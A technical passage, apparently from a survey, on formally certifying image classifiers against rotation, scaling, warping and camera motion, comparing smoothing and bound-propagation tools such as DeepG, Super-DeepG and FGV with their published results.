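The bound on L requires pixel values to change continuously with the angle. This fails near the corners of a square photograph, where a small turn can move a pixel's source point across the border and make its value jump from image content to padding. Li and colleagues therefore black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, a vignette that DistSPT also uses. Points inside the circle stay inside it at every angle, so the jumps disappear. The vignette removes about 21% of the image area.

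The mask also makes the padding rule irrelevant. Before adding noise, the deployed classifier masks every image it receives, which erases whatever filled the corners, whether black pixels, mirrored pixels or real scenery.

A circular mask does not help with scaling. As the picture shrinks, rows and columns at its edge abruptly turn black at certain scale factors. An image of W by H pixels has at most W + H such factors, and the procedure samples densely enough that each interval between samples contains at most one. It then compares each factor only with the sampled factor on the same side of the jump. This works for black padding. For other padding, Li and colleagues suggest blacking out everything that the smallest allowed scale would leave empty. With a smallest factor of 0.7, the blacked-out frame would cover about half of the image.

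### Results for rotation and scaling

These are the 2021 results of Li and colleagues on 500 test images per dataset. Rotations go up to 50 degrees either way on MNIST and 30 degrees on the other two datasets, and scale factors run from 0.7 to 1.3. In the "attacked" columns, an image counts as correct only if the classifier labels all 100 randomly deformed copies correctly.

| Test | σ | Smoothed, clean images | Smoothed, certified | Smoothed, attacked | Undefended, attacked | Seconds per image |
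|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, MNIST | 0.12 | 99.4% | 97.4% | 98.4% | 12.2% | 20 |
| Rotation, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 82.6% | 63.6% | 69.2% | 21.6% | 141 |
| Rotation, ImageNet | 0.5 | 46.2% | 30.4% | 37.8% | 40.0% | 2,358 |
| Scaling, MNIST | 0.12 | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 90.2% | 18 |
| Scaling, CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 79.8% | 58.8% | 67.2% | 51.6% | 42 |
| Scaling, ImageNet | 0.5 | 50.8% | 26.4% | 37.4% | 50.0% | 1,201 |

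On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy is higher than the undefended network's accuracy under random attack, so the defence helps. For rotation on CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy is about three times as high.

On ImageNet, the undefended network was slightly more accurate under random rotation, at 40.0% against the smoothed classifier's 37.8%. An attack that searches for bad angles step by step lowered the undefended network to 37.0%, while none of the attacks brought the smoothed classifier below 37.8%. Under scaling, the undefended network stayed about 13 points ahead even against the stronger attacks. Li and colleagues explain that a single rotation or scaling is too weak to defeat even an undefended ImageNet model, while their method greatly reduces accuracy on clean images, where the undefended network reached 74.4%. In these tests, the method therefore certified 30.4% of the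 ImageNet images but added little or no accuracy on deformed ones.

Most of that loss comes from the noise. For ImageNet rotations, the classifier with σ = 0.25 kept 55.6% accuracy on clean images, but its certified accuracy was only 9.8%. With σ = 1, certified accuracy was 20.0%. At σ = 0.25, the gap was probably too large for many images. Sampling more angles would shrink it, but certification at σ = 0.5 already took 39 minutes per image, or nearly two weeks for the 500 test images on the single graphics card that Li and colleagues used.

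Dense sampling also becomes impractical when there are several parameters. A grid of 556 angles and 556 scale factors has about 309,000 points, each of which needs its own pixel certificate, and six affine coefficients are out of reach. Li and colleagues avoid the grid where they can handle the second parameter with noise, for example by adding a random brightness shift with standard deviation σ_b to each noisy copy. A range of angles combined with brightness shifts of up to b then passes if

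R > √(M² + (σb/σ_b)²).

With R = 0.58, M = 0.3, σ = 0.25 and b = σ_b = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.39, so the combination passes. Even a brightness shift of 0.1 on ImageNet produces a large pixel distance, about 38.7 according to Li, Weber and colleagues in *Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Robustness Certification*.

Adding brightness shifts of up to 0.2 to the 30-degree rotations lowered certified accuracy only from 63.6% to 61.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.4% to 26.8% on ImageNet. Under random attack, the undefended ImageNet network dropped to 22.4% accuracy while the smoothed one kept 37.4%, so the defence does improve accuracy on ImageNet against this combination.

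### What the certificate assumes about the received image

The deployed classifier masks the received image, adds pixel noise and takes a vote, which is the same function used in the proof. A car photograph certified for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way therefore keeps its label when it arrives rotated by 17.3 degrees. The classifier doesn't need the angle as input, and it adds no interpolation error because it doesn't rotate the image again.

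Computing the certificate still requires the clean image, because all N sampled copies are rotations of it. The 30.4% on ImageNet is therefore a lower bound on accuracy for rotated copies of the test images, and an estimate for similar photographs. A user cannot determine from it whether the label of a particular incoming photograph is safe.

The proof also assumes that the received image is a single rotation of the clean one, computed with bilinear interpolation. A bicubic rotation, or two bilinear rotations in a row, gives slightly different pixel values, so the result is no longer on the curve. The unused margin R − M, which is 0.28 in the example with a gap of 0.3, covers small deviations of this kind. Physically turning the camera produces a new photograph, and the calculation does not bound its distance from a computed rotation. Li and colleagues mention real camera rotations only when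 discussing padding, and the mask solves only the padding problem.

### Replacing the deformation with a fitted network

The bound on the gap relies on an explicit formula for where each pixel's value comes from. Some image changes have no convenient formula, such as the blur from a camera that zooms during the exposure. For these, *GSmooth* trains a second neural network to imitate the change. This network computes

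H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)),

where F₁ turns the parameter θ into a code, F₂ turns the image x into another code of the same length, and H turns the sum into the deformed image. The smoothed classifier applies the imitation to the received image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ₁ on the parameter and σ₂ on the summed code.

In the version used in practice, F₁ is linear, so its code changes at a constant rate A₁ as the parameter grows. Let J(ξ) be the rate at which F₂'s code for an already deformed image changes with that image's parameter ξ. The certified radius, in units of the parameter, is

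R = (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)) / (2K), where K is the maximum over ξ of √(1/σ₁² + ‖J(ξ) − A₁‖²/σ₂²).

If J equals A₁ everywhere, K is 1/σ₁ and the formula gives the usual Gaussian radius. This is the case when deforming twice adds the parameters. Any mismatch shrinks the radius, but the noise on the code limits how much. For example, with σ₁ = 10 degrees, σ₂ = 0.2 and a largest mismatch of 0.02 per degree, the radius is the same as for ordinary smoothing with a standard deviation of 7.1 degrees.

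This approach did slightly worse than dense sampling on rotation and scaling. It certified 95.7% of MNIST images for rotations within 50 degrees, compared with 97.4% for dense sampling, and 54.3% of CIFAR-10 images under scaling, compared with 58.8%. It also certified images against changes that none of the earlier methods in the comparison could handle, such as zoom blur (44.6% of CIFAR-10 images) and rotational blur (39.7%).

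The theorem behind these figures covers images that the fitted network produces. *GSmooth* extends it to the real transformation by proving that the radius is still at least R(1 − Aε). Here ε bounds the L2 distance between the network's image and the real deformed image, and A depends on how sensitive the network is to its inputs. The reported accuracies are supposed to include this correction, but the paper gives no values for A or ε. A valid ε must bound the error for every parameter in the range, whereas training only makes the average error on sample images small.

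The constant K has a similar problem, because *GSmooth* finds it by searching the parameter range and optimising numerically at each point. Such a search can miss the true maximum, which makes the certified radius too large. Li and colleagues rule out this error for rotation by bounding what can happen between neighbouring fine angles. Without a comparable bound on K and a proven value of ε, a *GSmooth* radius for real zoom blur is an estimate.

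## Bounding every pixel over a range of parameters

The certificates so far apply to smoothed classifiers. Another family of methods certifies an ordinary network that labels each image in one pass. These methods bound the brightness of each pixel over a range of angles, carry the bounds through the network layer by layer, and check that the correct class scores highest for every image within those bounds. They use no random noise, so the proof has no failure probability.

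### Bounds that depend on the angle

Suppose the white stroke from the earlier examples moves right by t pixels, with t between 0 and 1. Bilinear interpolation gives its old column the brightness A = 1 − t and the next column the brightness B = t. Over this range, each column takes every value from 0 to 1. A method that stores only one interval per pixel therefore has to allow all combinations, including A = B = 0, which is the blank image. It can certify the label "1" only if the network also labels the blank image "1". Storing both values as functions of t preserves the relation A + B = 1, which rules out the blank image.

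The functions of t can also be carried through the network. Suppose the score for "1" minus the score for "blank" is

A + B − 0.6 · max(0, A − B).

The usual nonlinear step in these networks is the ReLU, max(0, z). Here z = A − B = 1 − 2t, which runs from 1 to −1, and over that range the line (z + 1)/2 never falls below max(0, z). Replacing the ReLU with this line gives a difference of at least 1 − 0.6(1 − t) = 0.4 + 0.6t, which is positive for every t, so "1" always has the higher score. The proof fails with intervals alone, because the difference is 0 for the blank image.

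A real network has thousands of such steps. Each straight-line replacement loses a little precision, and the losses add up from layer to layer. Certification can tolerate more of this loss when the pixel bounds at the input are tight.

### DeepG's three steps

When an image rotates, the brightness of a pixel follows a curve instead of a straight line. DeepG, a tool by Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, encloses this curve between two straight lines. It finds the lower line as follows, and the upper one in the same way:

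1. Sample some angles, compute the pixel's value at each, and fit the line that stays below all samples with the smallest average gap.
2. Bound how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change with the angle.
3. Use this slope bound to find how far the curve could dip below the line between samples, and lower the line by that amount.

Balunović and colleagues illustrate this with one pixel of a handwritten digit rotated by up to 45 degrees, or 0.785 radians. They sample five angles and get the line 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle in radians. The last row below shows an angle they did not sample.

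| Angle φ | Pixel value | Fitted line | Lowered line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 0.785 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The fitted line touches the first and last samples but is not yet a valid lower bound. At φ = 0.785 it lies above the pixel's value, and at φ = 0 it equals 1.07, above the maximum pixel value of 1.

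For the second step, DeepG differentiates the pixel's value with interval arithmetic. We can get a rough value by hand using the slope bound from dense sampling. This pixel is 2.55 pixels from the centre, so its brightness changes by at most √2 · 2.55 = 3.6 per radian. The line falls by 0.9 per radian, so the gap between them changes by at most 4.5 per radian.

In the third step, DeepG divides the range of angles into cells and measures the gap at the centre of each. The gap elsewhere in a cell differs from this value by at most the slope bound times half the cell's width. DeepG keeps splitting the cell with the largest possible violation until the remaining uncertainty is below a chosen tolerance. In the example, the search returns a violation of 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, so DeepG lowers the line by their sum, 0.10, to 0.97 − 0.90φ.

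The curve has a kink, and therefore no derivative, wherever the source point crosses from one group of four pixels to the next. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proves that the largest slope between the kinks is still a valid bound, because the curve is continuous. The curve must also be continuous at the image border, and the usual interpolation formula ensures this by fading the brightness to black over the width of one pixel. These methods therefore don't need the circular mask that Li and colleagues use.

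Bounds that account for the angle certify far more images. For MNIST rotations within 30 degrees, DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified images, while interval bounds certified 7.1%. For shifts of up to 2 pixels along each axis, DeepG certified 77% and interval bounds certified 0%.

The number of images that can be certified also depends on how the network was trained. With ordinary training, DeepG certified 12% of images for the same shifts. Training on randomly shifted images raised this to 46.5%, and adding adversarial pixel noise to the training raised it to 77%. Balunović and colleagues explain that the slack in the pixel bounds acts like noise on the pixels, so a network that tolerates noise is easier to certify.

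### A closed-form fit and a fixed mesh

DeepG solves a separate linear program for every pixel and refines its cells one after another, which makes it slow. In April 2026, Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace lab ONERA released Super-DeepG, which replaces both procedures with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once.

The new fit uses the fact that the best line always touches at least one sample. Suppose it touches the sample at angle θₚ. To stay below the other samples, its slope must be

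- at least the largest slope from this sample to any sample on its left, and
- at most the smallest slope from this sample to any sample on its right.

The average gap depends only on the line's height at the mean of the sampled angles. The best slope is therefore the smallest allowed if θₚ lies to the right of the mean, and the largest allowed if it lies to the left. In the example the mean is 0.38, so the best slope for the sample at 0.7 is the smallest allowed, (0.98 − 0.44)/(0.1 − 0.7) = −0.9, which gives DeepG's line again. Super-DeepG tries every sample as the touching point and keeps the best valid line.

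The formula printed in the paper swaps the two cases. If the program had the same mistake, the bounds would be looser but still valid, because the last step corrects any line.

For that last step, Super-DeepG divides the range into N equal cells from the start. To guarantee a tolerance ε with slope bound L over a range of width w, it needs

N ≥ Lw/(2ε).

For the example pixel, this is 4.5 · 0.785/0.04, or 89 cells. A fixed mesh evaluates many cells that DeepG would skip, but it can evaluate them all at the same time.

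On MNIST rotations within 30 degrees, Super-DeepG took 0.40 seconds per image while DeepG took 210.72, and both certified 98% of the first 100 test images. Part of this speedup comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on a 20-core processor and Super-DeepG on a graphics card. Cohen and colleagues also note that DeepG ran more slowly on their machine than its original paper reports.

### Splitting the range

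Two straight lines fit a short stretch of a curve much better than a long one, so all these tools split the range of angles into pieces and certify each piece separately. The certificate for the whole range holds only if every piece passes. Neighbouring pieces share their endpoints, so no angle is left out.

Super-DeepG certified 86% of the MNIST images with ten pieces of 6 degrees. It certified 98%, every image the network classified correctly, with 60 pieces of 1 degree. Where the curve is smooth, the gap between the curve and the line shrinks with the square of the piece's width, so pieces one sixth as wide have a gap one thirty-sixth as large, whereas an interval's width shrinks only sixfold.

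The finer split was also faster, taking 0.40 seconds instead of 1.14. Each 6-degree piece used 14,500 cells and 1,000 sampled angles, while each 1-degree piece needed only about 250 cells and 10 samples. Using 15,000 cells in total instead of 145,000 saved more time than the 50 extra passes through the network added.

With several parameters, the total number of pieces is the product of the numbers for each parameter. For shifts of up to one pixel along each axis, pieces 0.2 pixels wide make a grid of 100 squares, and Super-DeepG took 1.34 seconds per image with this grid. Ten pieces for each of the six affine coefficients would make a million pieces, and the mesh inside each piece would grow in the same way.

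### Precision and speed of the alternatives

Batten and colleagues try to avoid splitting by bounding the curve with several lines on each side, taking the highest of the lower lines as the lower bound and the lowest of the upper lines as the upper bound. The enclosure stays convex, so one run of the network verifier can handle the whole range. For a small convolutional network and rotations within 10 degrees, this raised the certified share of 50 MNIST images from 20% to 48%. However, a convex enclosure cannot follow a curve that rises and falls repeatedly, no matter how many lines it uses, while splitting the range can.

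Batten and colleagues' verifier also contributed to the gains. It solves a mixed-integer program, which can represent ReLU steps exactly but takes far longer on large networks. On MNIST with rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, DeepG's original setup certified 87.8% of the correctly classified images. Single lines with the new verifier certified 90.8%, and two lines per side certified 92.9%, at 28.3 seconds per image. Batten and colleagues describe this test as ten pieces of 3 degrees, which would cover only half of the 60-degree range. Cohen and colleagues list the pieces as 6 degrees wide.

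Semantify-NN, a 2020 tool by Mohapatra and colleagues, treats the rotation as extra layers in front of the network. It bounds each operation separately, such as the sine, the cosine and the absolute values in the interpolation formula. Any standard verifier can handle such layers, but this approach loses some of the information about how each operation's inputs depend on the same angle. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. DeepG avoids these losses by bounding the final pixel value.

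*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) presents the fastest tool, the Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV). FGV bounds pixels with plain intervals, which are loose, and compensates by using tiny pieces of the parameter range and a specially trained network. Source positions and interpolation weights depend on the angle and the image size but not on the picture, so FGV saves time by computing them once for a whole batch. It also skips the weights that are zero, typically more than 99.5% of them. For a batch of 256 MNIST images, FGV computed the pixel bounds in 0.0029 seconds, compared with 33 seconds for Semantify-NN.

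This is fast enough to use during training. In certified geometric training (CGT), each step draws a random angle θ and minimises

κ · (loss at θ) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss between θ − ν and θ + ν).

FGV computes the worst case, ν sets the size of the pieces, and κ balances accuracy against certifiability. The network learns to give the right answer even when the verifier's bounds are loose.

The table compares the tools on MNIST rotations within 30 degrees. "Noise-trained" refers to the network of Balunović and colleagues, which was tested on 100 images, while the CGT network was tested on 10,000. The piecewise-linear figure is the published result converted to a share of all 100 images.

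| Tool | Network | Piece size | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGV | Noise-trained | 0.0025° | 70% | 2.81 |
| DeepG | Noise-trained | 6° | 86% | 48.38 |
| Super-DeepG | Noise-trained | 6° | 86% | 1.14 |
| Piecewise linear | Noise-trained | 6° | 91% | 28.3 |
| DeepG | Noise-trained | 1° | 98% | 210.72 |
| Super-DeepG | Noise-trained | 1° | 98% | 0.40 |
| FGV | CGT | 0.25° | 94.2% | 0.0020 |
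| Super-DeepG | CGT | 2° | 94.3% | 0.17 |

On the noise-trained network, FGV does not get past 70%, even with pieces ten times smaller. On the CGT network, it is about 85 times as fast as Super-DeepG at the same certified share. Cohen and colleagues chose the piece size there to match FGV's result, so Super-DeepG might be able to certify more than 94.3%. Super-DeepG is the better choice for certifying an existing network. FGV makes sense if one can retrain the network or has to certify very many images.

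Matched training also works for networks that output a number. Yang and colleagues trained a network to predict a car's steering angle from a road photograph and certified it for rotations within 2 degrees. With ordinary training, the certified range of steering angles was 180 degrees wide, too wide to be useful. With CGT, the range averaged 5.4 degrees, and the typical error on unrotated photographs was slightly lower.

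### Larger images and networks

TinyImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. Cohen and colleagues tested a network from a 2024 verification competition that had no special training against geometric changes. It labelled 59 of 100 test images correctly, and Super-DeepG certified 18 of those for rotations within 5 degrees. This required 500 pieces and 3.73 seconds per image. The other 41 may include some that the network mislabels at some angle in that range and some for which the bounds were too loose.

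The same network did better on smaller changes, with 36% certified for scaling by up to 2% and 48% for shearing by up to 2%. FGV came within one percentage point of both figures, but for rotation it reached only 10% before running out of memory.

Matched training did not solve the problem on TinyImageNet. The CGT network for rotations classified only 26% of unrotated images correctly, and both tools certified about 13% of images for rotations within 5 degrees.

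Deeper networks can be certified if the parameter range is small. Balunović and colleagues certified a residual network with 312,000 neurons for CIFAR-10 rotations within 2 degrees. The network had 83.8% accuracy, and DeepG certified 91.1% of the images, apparently counting only those classified correctly. Verification took almost nine minutes per image, whereas computing the pixel bounds took 25 seconds. At this size, verifying the network takes most of the time, so faster pixel bounds alone would not help much.

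Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025) report results for ImageNet networks as large as ResNet-152 and for vision transformers in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*. Their method searches the parameter range for the network's worst output and estimates how fast the output can change between the points it has tried. If the estimate is too low, the method may miss a counterexample. They give conditions under which the method is provably sound; outside those conditions, the result is strong evidence but not a certificate. They found no wrong results on a large set of benchmarks.

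### Vector fields

For free vector fields, Ruoss and colleagues limit each pixel's displacement to δ and, optionally, the flow between neighbouring pixels.

Without a flow limit, the tightest interval for a pixel is easy to compute. If δ limits the displacement along each axis separately, the pixel can take its value from any point in a square. The pixel grid cuts this square into rectangles, and within each one the interpolated brightness is a + bv + cw + dvw, where v and w are the two displacements. With either displacement fixed, this expression is linear in the other, so its minimum and maximum over each rectangle occur at corners. Checking the corners of all the rectangles gives the exact interval for each colour channel, without sampling or a slope bound.

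Linear bounds alone add little here, because the pixels no longer share a parameter. Ruoss and colleagues show this with two neighbouring pixels x₀ and x₁ that can each move by up to 0.5 pixels. In their toy network, the correct class wins whenever x₁ − x₀ exceeds 0.125. If v and w now stand for the horizontal displacements of the two pixels, their linear bounds give

x₁ − x₀ − 0.125 ≥ 0.25 + 0.5w − 0.25v.

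At w = −0.5 and v = 0.5, the right-hand side is −0.125, the same value that intervals give, so the proof fails. But if v and w can differ by at most 0.25, the worst case is w = −0.5 and v = −0.25, where the right-hand side is 0.0625 and the proof succeeds.

The table shows the share of images certified, out of 100 per dataset, at δ = 0.4 pixels. The linear verifier is the one DeepG uses, and the mixed-integer verifier had a limit of five minutes per image.

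| Flow limit | MNIST, linear | MNIST, mixed-integer | CIFAR-10, linear | CIFAR-10, mixed-integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 89% | 31% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 91% | 32% | 46% |
| 0.01 | 75% | 98% | 35% | 67% |
| 0.001 | 77% | 99% | 37% | 69% |

The rise from 6% to 77% on MNIST still falls short of the 89% that the better verifier reached without any flow limit. A tighter limit also shrinks the set of deformations that the proof covers. At a limit of 0.001, the displacements of two opposite corners of an MNIST image can differ by at most 0.054 pixels along each axis, because the corners are 54 neighbour-to-neighbour steps apart. The last row therefore covers little more than shifts of the whole image by up to 0.4 pixels. A limit of 0.1 still allows visible bending, and it raises the mixed-integer verifier's result on CIFAR-10 by 8 points.

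### Deterministic against statistical guarantees

At the usual failure probability of 0.001 per image, smoothing can produce up to ten wrong certificates on average over 10,000 test images. Yang and colleagues consider that unacceptable for applications such as driving. The methods in this section have no such failure probability, and repeating the calculation gives the same guarantee.

Methods that bound every pixel also need less computation at deployment, because the certified classifier is the network itself. It labels each image in one pass, whereas a smoothed classifier needs many. These methods also don't add noise that would lower accuracy, although the training that makes a network certifiable may lower it.

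Smoothing handles much larger networks than deterministic methods do. Li and colleagues certified 30.4% on ImageNet, with much larger images and a range six times as wide as in the deterministic result of 18% on TinyImageNet. On MNIST the deterministic tools now do about as well, certifying 98% within 30 degrees in under half a second, while dense sampling certifies 97.4% within 50 degrees in 20 seconds.

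### What soundness still assumes

As with dense sampling, the proof starts from the clean image, so it does not show whether the label of a particular incoming photograph is safe. It also covers only a single rotation with bilinear interpolation and the padding described above.

Even saving the rotated image can move it outside the bounds. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels, so saving rounds each value by up to 0.002. In its 1-degree MNIST test, Super-DeepG placed its bounding lines with a tolerance of 0.001, so their margin may be smaller than the rounding error. Widening the bounds by 0.002 on each side before running the verifier would account for this error.

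The network's own arithmetic is a harder problem, because most proofs treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round after every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for images that a formally verified certifier had approved but whose label changed because of rounding. Those certificates covered changes bounded by a pixel norm, but a deformation certificate depends on the network's arithmetic in the same way.

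For normally trained networks, Murray found such failures only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the usual radii, a search over ordinary 8-bit images found none.

Failures do appear at the usual radii if an attacker chooses the network's weights. Murray added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes nearly cancel. But near one million, single-precision numbers are about 0.06 apart, so rounding errors exceed the small differences that decide the label. The altered network still had 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found a counterexample within the certified radius. The same method produced 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10, 7.9% of those issued.

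The order of operations also matters. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when computed left to right, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such differences to build networks that detect the precision or order of operations used by the machine running them and change their outputs accordingly. None of the verifiers they tested caught this behavior. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still compute something else.

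The certifier's own calculations can be wrong too. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an earlier certifier that computed a slope bound of exactly 0 for a network with tiny weights. That bound implies that the network's output never changes, but the label the network assigns flips with the sign of the input.

Some verifiers account for rounding, but they can certify fewer inputs as a result. The graphics-processor version of ERAN, the verification toolkit that DeepG uses, includes single-precision rounding in its bounds. In Murray's tests, this made it lose most of its certificates on most of the networks. Murray's own method lost few except on CIFAR-10, but it covers only pixel-norm certificates for fully connected networks. Rounding is unlikely to invalidate a rotation certificate for a network that a team has trained itself,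 but if the network comes from an untrusted supplier, a certificate that ignores rounding does not rule out a deliberately hidden failure.

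## Certifying against camera motion

Rotating a picture by 10 degrees in software moves every pixel around the picture's centre. A camera produces this change only if it rolls about its line of sight. If it pans, tilts or changes position, the perspective changes, and the new photograph can show things the old one did not. A certificate against such motion therefore needs physical parameters, such as angles in degrees and positions in metres, and a model of how they determine the picture.

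### Depth and hidden surfaces

In the standard pinhole model, a point X metres to the right of the camera and Z metres in front of it appears fX/Z pixels to the right of the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 1,000 and the camera moves 10 centimetres sideways. A road sign 5 metres away then shifts by 20 pixels and a wall 50 metres away by 2 pixels, so no single shift of the whole image reproduces both. Part of the wall that the sign hid also comes into view, and the original image has no pixel values for it.

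Rotating the camera in place is easier to model. If it rotates about its optical centre, objects on the same line of sight stay aligned, so nothing emerges from behind anything else. The formula doesn't depend on depth, and one can compute the new image from the old one, except for a strip at the border.

### Homographies

A homography is a map between two pictures that keeps straight lines straight but may make parallel lines converge. It sends the pixel (u₀, v₀) to

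u = (H₁₁u₀ + H₁₂v₀ + H₁₃) / (H₃₁u₀ + H₃₂v₀ + H₃₃),

and v has the same denominator with the second row of H on top. Affine maps are the special case in which the denominator is always 1.

Two photographs of the same flat surface are related by a homography. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use this to turn a camera's pose into pixel values. A scene point X, in the first camera's coordinates, has the coordinates RX + t in the second camera, where R is the rotation between the two and t the translation. If the point lies on the plane nᵀX + d = 0, then −nᵀX/d equals 1. Multiplying t by this factor gives

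RX + t = (R − t nᵀ/d) X.

One matrix now moves every point of the plane, without requiring each point's depth. The homography is H = K(R − t nᵀ/d)K⁻¹, where the matrix K contains the focal length and the image centre. If the translation t is zero, the plane's parameters n and d drop out of the formula, so a pure rotation doesn't require a flat scene.

### Bounding a pixel under a pan

For a pan (or yaw) by the angle ψ, the pixel (u, v) takes its value from the position

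u₀ = x_c + f · tan(ψ + arctan((u − x_c)/f)),
v₀ = y_c + f(v − y_c) / (f cos ψ − (u − x_c) sin ψ),

where (x_c, y_c) is the image centre. On an image 32 pixels wide with f = 48, a pan of 5 degrees makes the centre pixel take its value from 4.2 pixels further along the row. The offset is 4.5 pixels at one edge and 4.8 at the other, and vertical distances from the centre line change by at most about 3%. At this size, a small pan is mostly a sideways shift.

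Durand and colleagues then bound each pixel's brightness with the piecewise-linear method of Batten and colleagues, which requires the speed at which the source position moves. The horizontal speed is f + (u₀ − x_c)²/f pixels per radian. In the example, this is 0.84 pixels per degree at the centre and 1.0 at the far edge.

The formula is undefined when its denominator is zero, which happens when a pixel's new line of sight is parallel to the old image plane. In the tests, this would take a pan of at least 72 degrees. That figure implies a focal length of about 1.5 image widths, as in the example.

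Durand and colleagues corrected their code in April 2026. The earlier version omitted the slope of the fitted line when bounding how fast the gap between the line and the curve can change. If that bound is too small, the final lines may fail to enclose the curve, so anyone reusing the tool should check that they have the corrected version.

For ordinary image rotations of up to 5 degrees, their implementation took 99 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 910 seconds for their reimplementation of the earlier method. Much of the speedup came from processing pixels in parallel and splitting the range at the start.

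### Results on competition networks

They tested networks from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, on 100 images per dataset. The table gives the percentage certified. The third column describes how the motion changes the picture of a flat floor seen by a level camera.

| Camera motion | Range | Effect | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0 to 5° | rotation | 61 | 69 |
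| Pitch | 0 to 5° | perspective | 5 | 10 |
| Yaw | 0 to 5° | perspective | 25 | 7 |
| Forward | 0 to 1 m | perspective | 50 | 21 |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | shear | 73 | 83 |
| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | vertical stretch | 53 | 24 |

Roll, sideways and vertical motion are affine here, although the paper lists the results for all six motions under a non-affine heading. Durand and colleagues say the results for roll and sideways motion are good because training often includes such changes. How far the image moves may matter just as much. A 5-degree roll moves the corners of an MNIST image by 1.7 pixels and leaves the centre in place, while a 5-degree yaw moves the whole digit by almost 4 pixels if the focal length is about 1.5 image widths.

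The ranges in metres mean little for these datasets, because a handwritten digit does not lie on a floor and the effect of a 1-metre move depends entirely on the assumed camera height. The simple formulas also move everything above the horizon as if it were part of the floor.

An image can fail certification even if the classifier labels it correctly under every camera movement in the range, because the verifier, VENUS, searches the whole region between the bounding lines, which includes pictures that no camera pose produces. For MNIST, the certified share of images fell from 76% for yaws of up to 1 degree to 25% for yaws of up to 5 degrees and zero for yaws of up to 10. Some of this decline must come from looser bounds, since each range was certified in one piece. Splitting each range, as Super-DeepG does for image rotations, would probably help.

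None of the German traffic-sign images received a certificate for any motion, but 178 of the 600 attempts timed out. The network is also known to be fragile. It belongs to a family whose weights are restricted to −1 and 1. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) tested this family against small pixel-norm changes in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples in 43 of 45 cases and proved none safe.

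### A runway classifier

The most realistic test in the homography paper uses a network that detects whether the runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue a landing. Durand and colleagues trained it on synthetic images of landing approaches, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels so that the verifier could process them. The network classified 594 of 656 test images correctly and missed 26 of 187 runways.

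Certification succeeded for 16% of the correctly classified images tested against camera translations of 10 centimetres, and for 1% of those tested against rotations of 1 degree. Training had included random rotations of up to 10 degrees and random perspective changes, but no method designed to make the network easier to certify.

The 16% is hard to interpret without the camera's assumed height. If a level camera is 100 metres above flat ground, moving it 10 centimetres sideways shears the image, shifting the bottom row by 0.016 pixels. At a height of 1 metre, the same move shifts that row by 1.6 pixels. A certificate in centimetres should state the height and plane it assumes.

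### MetaRoom

Indoor scenes are rarely flat, so the MetaRoom benchmark represents each room as a dense cloud of coloured points. To render the view from a new camera position, one projects all the points into the image and keeps only the nearest one in each pixel. This handles depth and occlusion, provided the cloud contains the surfaces that come into view.

Each test varies one motion parameter, either a translation along one axis or a rotation about one axis. The verifiers receive an interval for each pixel, from the lowest to the highest value it takes over the parameter's range. The networks have four or six convolutional layers and classify 32 by 56 pixel images into 20 classes.

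This step discards the single parameter, so a verifier receives 5,376 separate intervals, one per pixel and colour channel, and has to cover every combination of values within them. The ranges of camera motion are also extremely small, for example 10 micrometres or 0.00025 degrees either way. No camera mount is steady to within 10 micrometres, and the angle is 4,000 times smaller than the 1 degree in the runway test.

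Within these ranges, most tools did well in 2025. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each settled 99 of the 100 cases, proving 94 and finding counterexamples for 5, while nnenum settled only 51. PyRAT settled all 100 under the strict rules, but when Kaulen and colleagues allowed counterexamples a tolerance of one millionth, two of its 97 proofs counted as wrong. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a counterexample that works only with a tolerance can no longer overturn a proof in the 2026 competition, which ran MetaRoom again.

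The competition only checks whether the label is constant inside the intervals. A proof of this applies to the camera motion if the intervals contain every picture in the range of motion, which depends on how the benchmark's makers computed the intervals.

### Smoothing over camera poses

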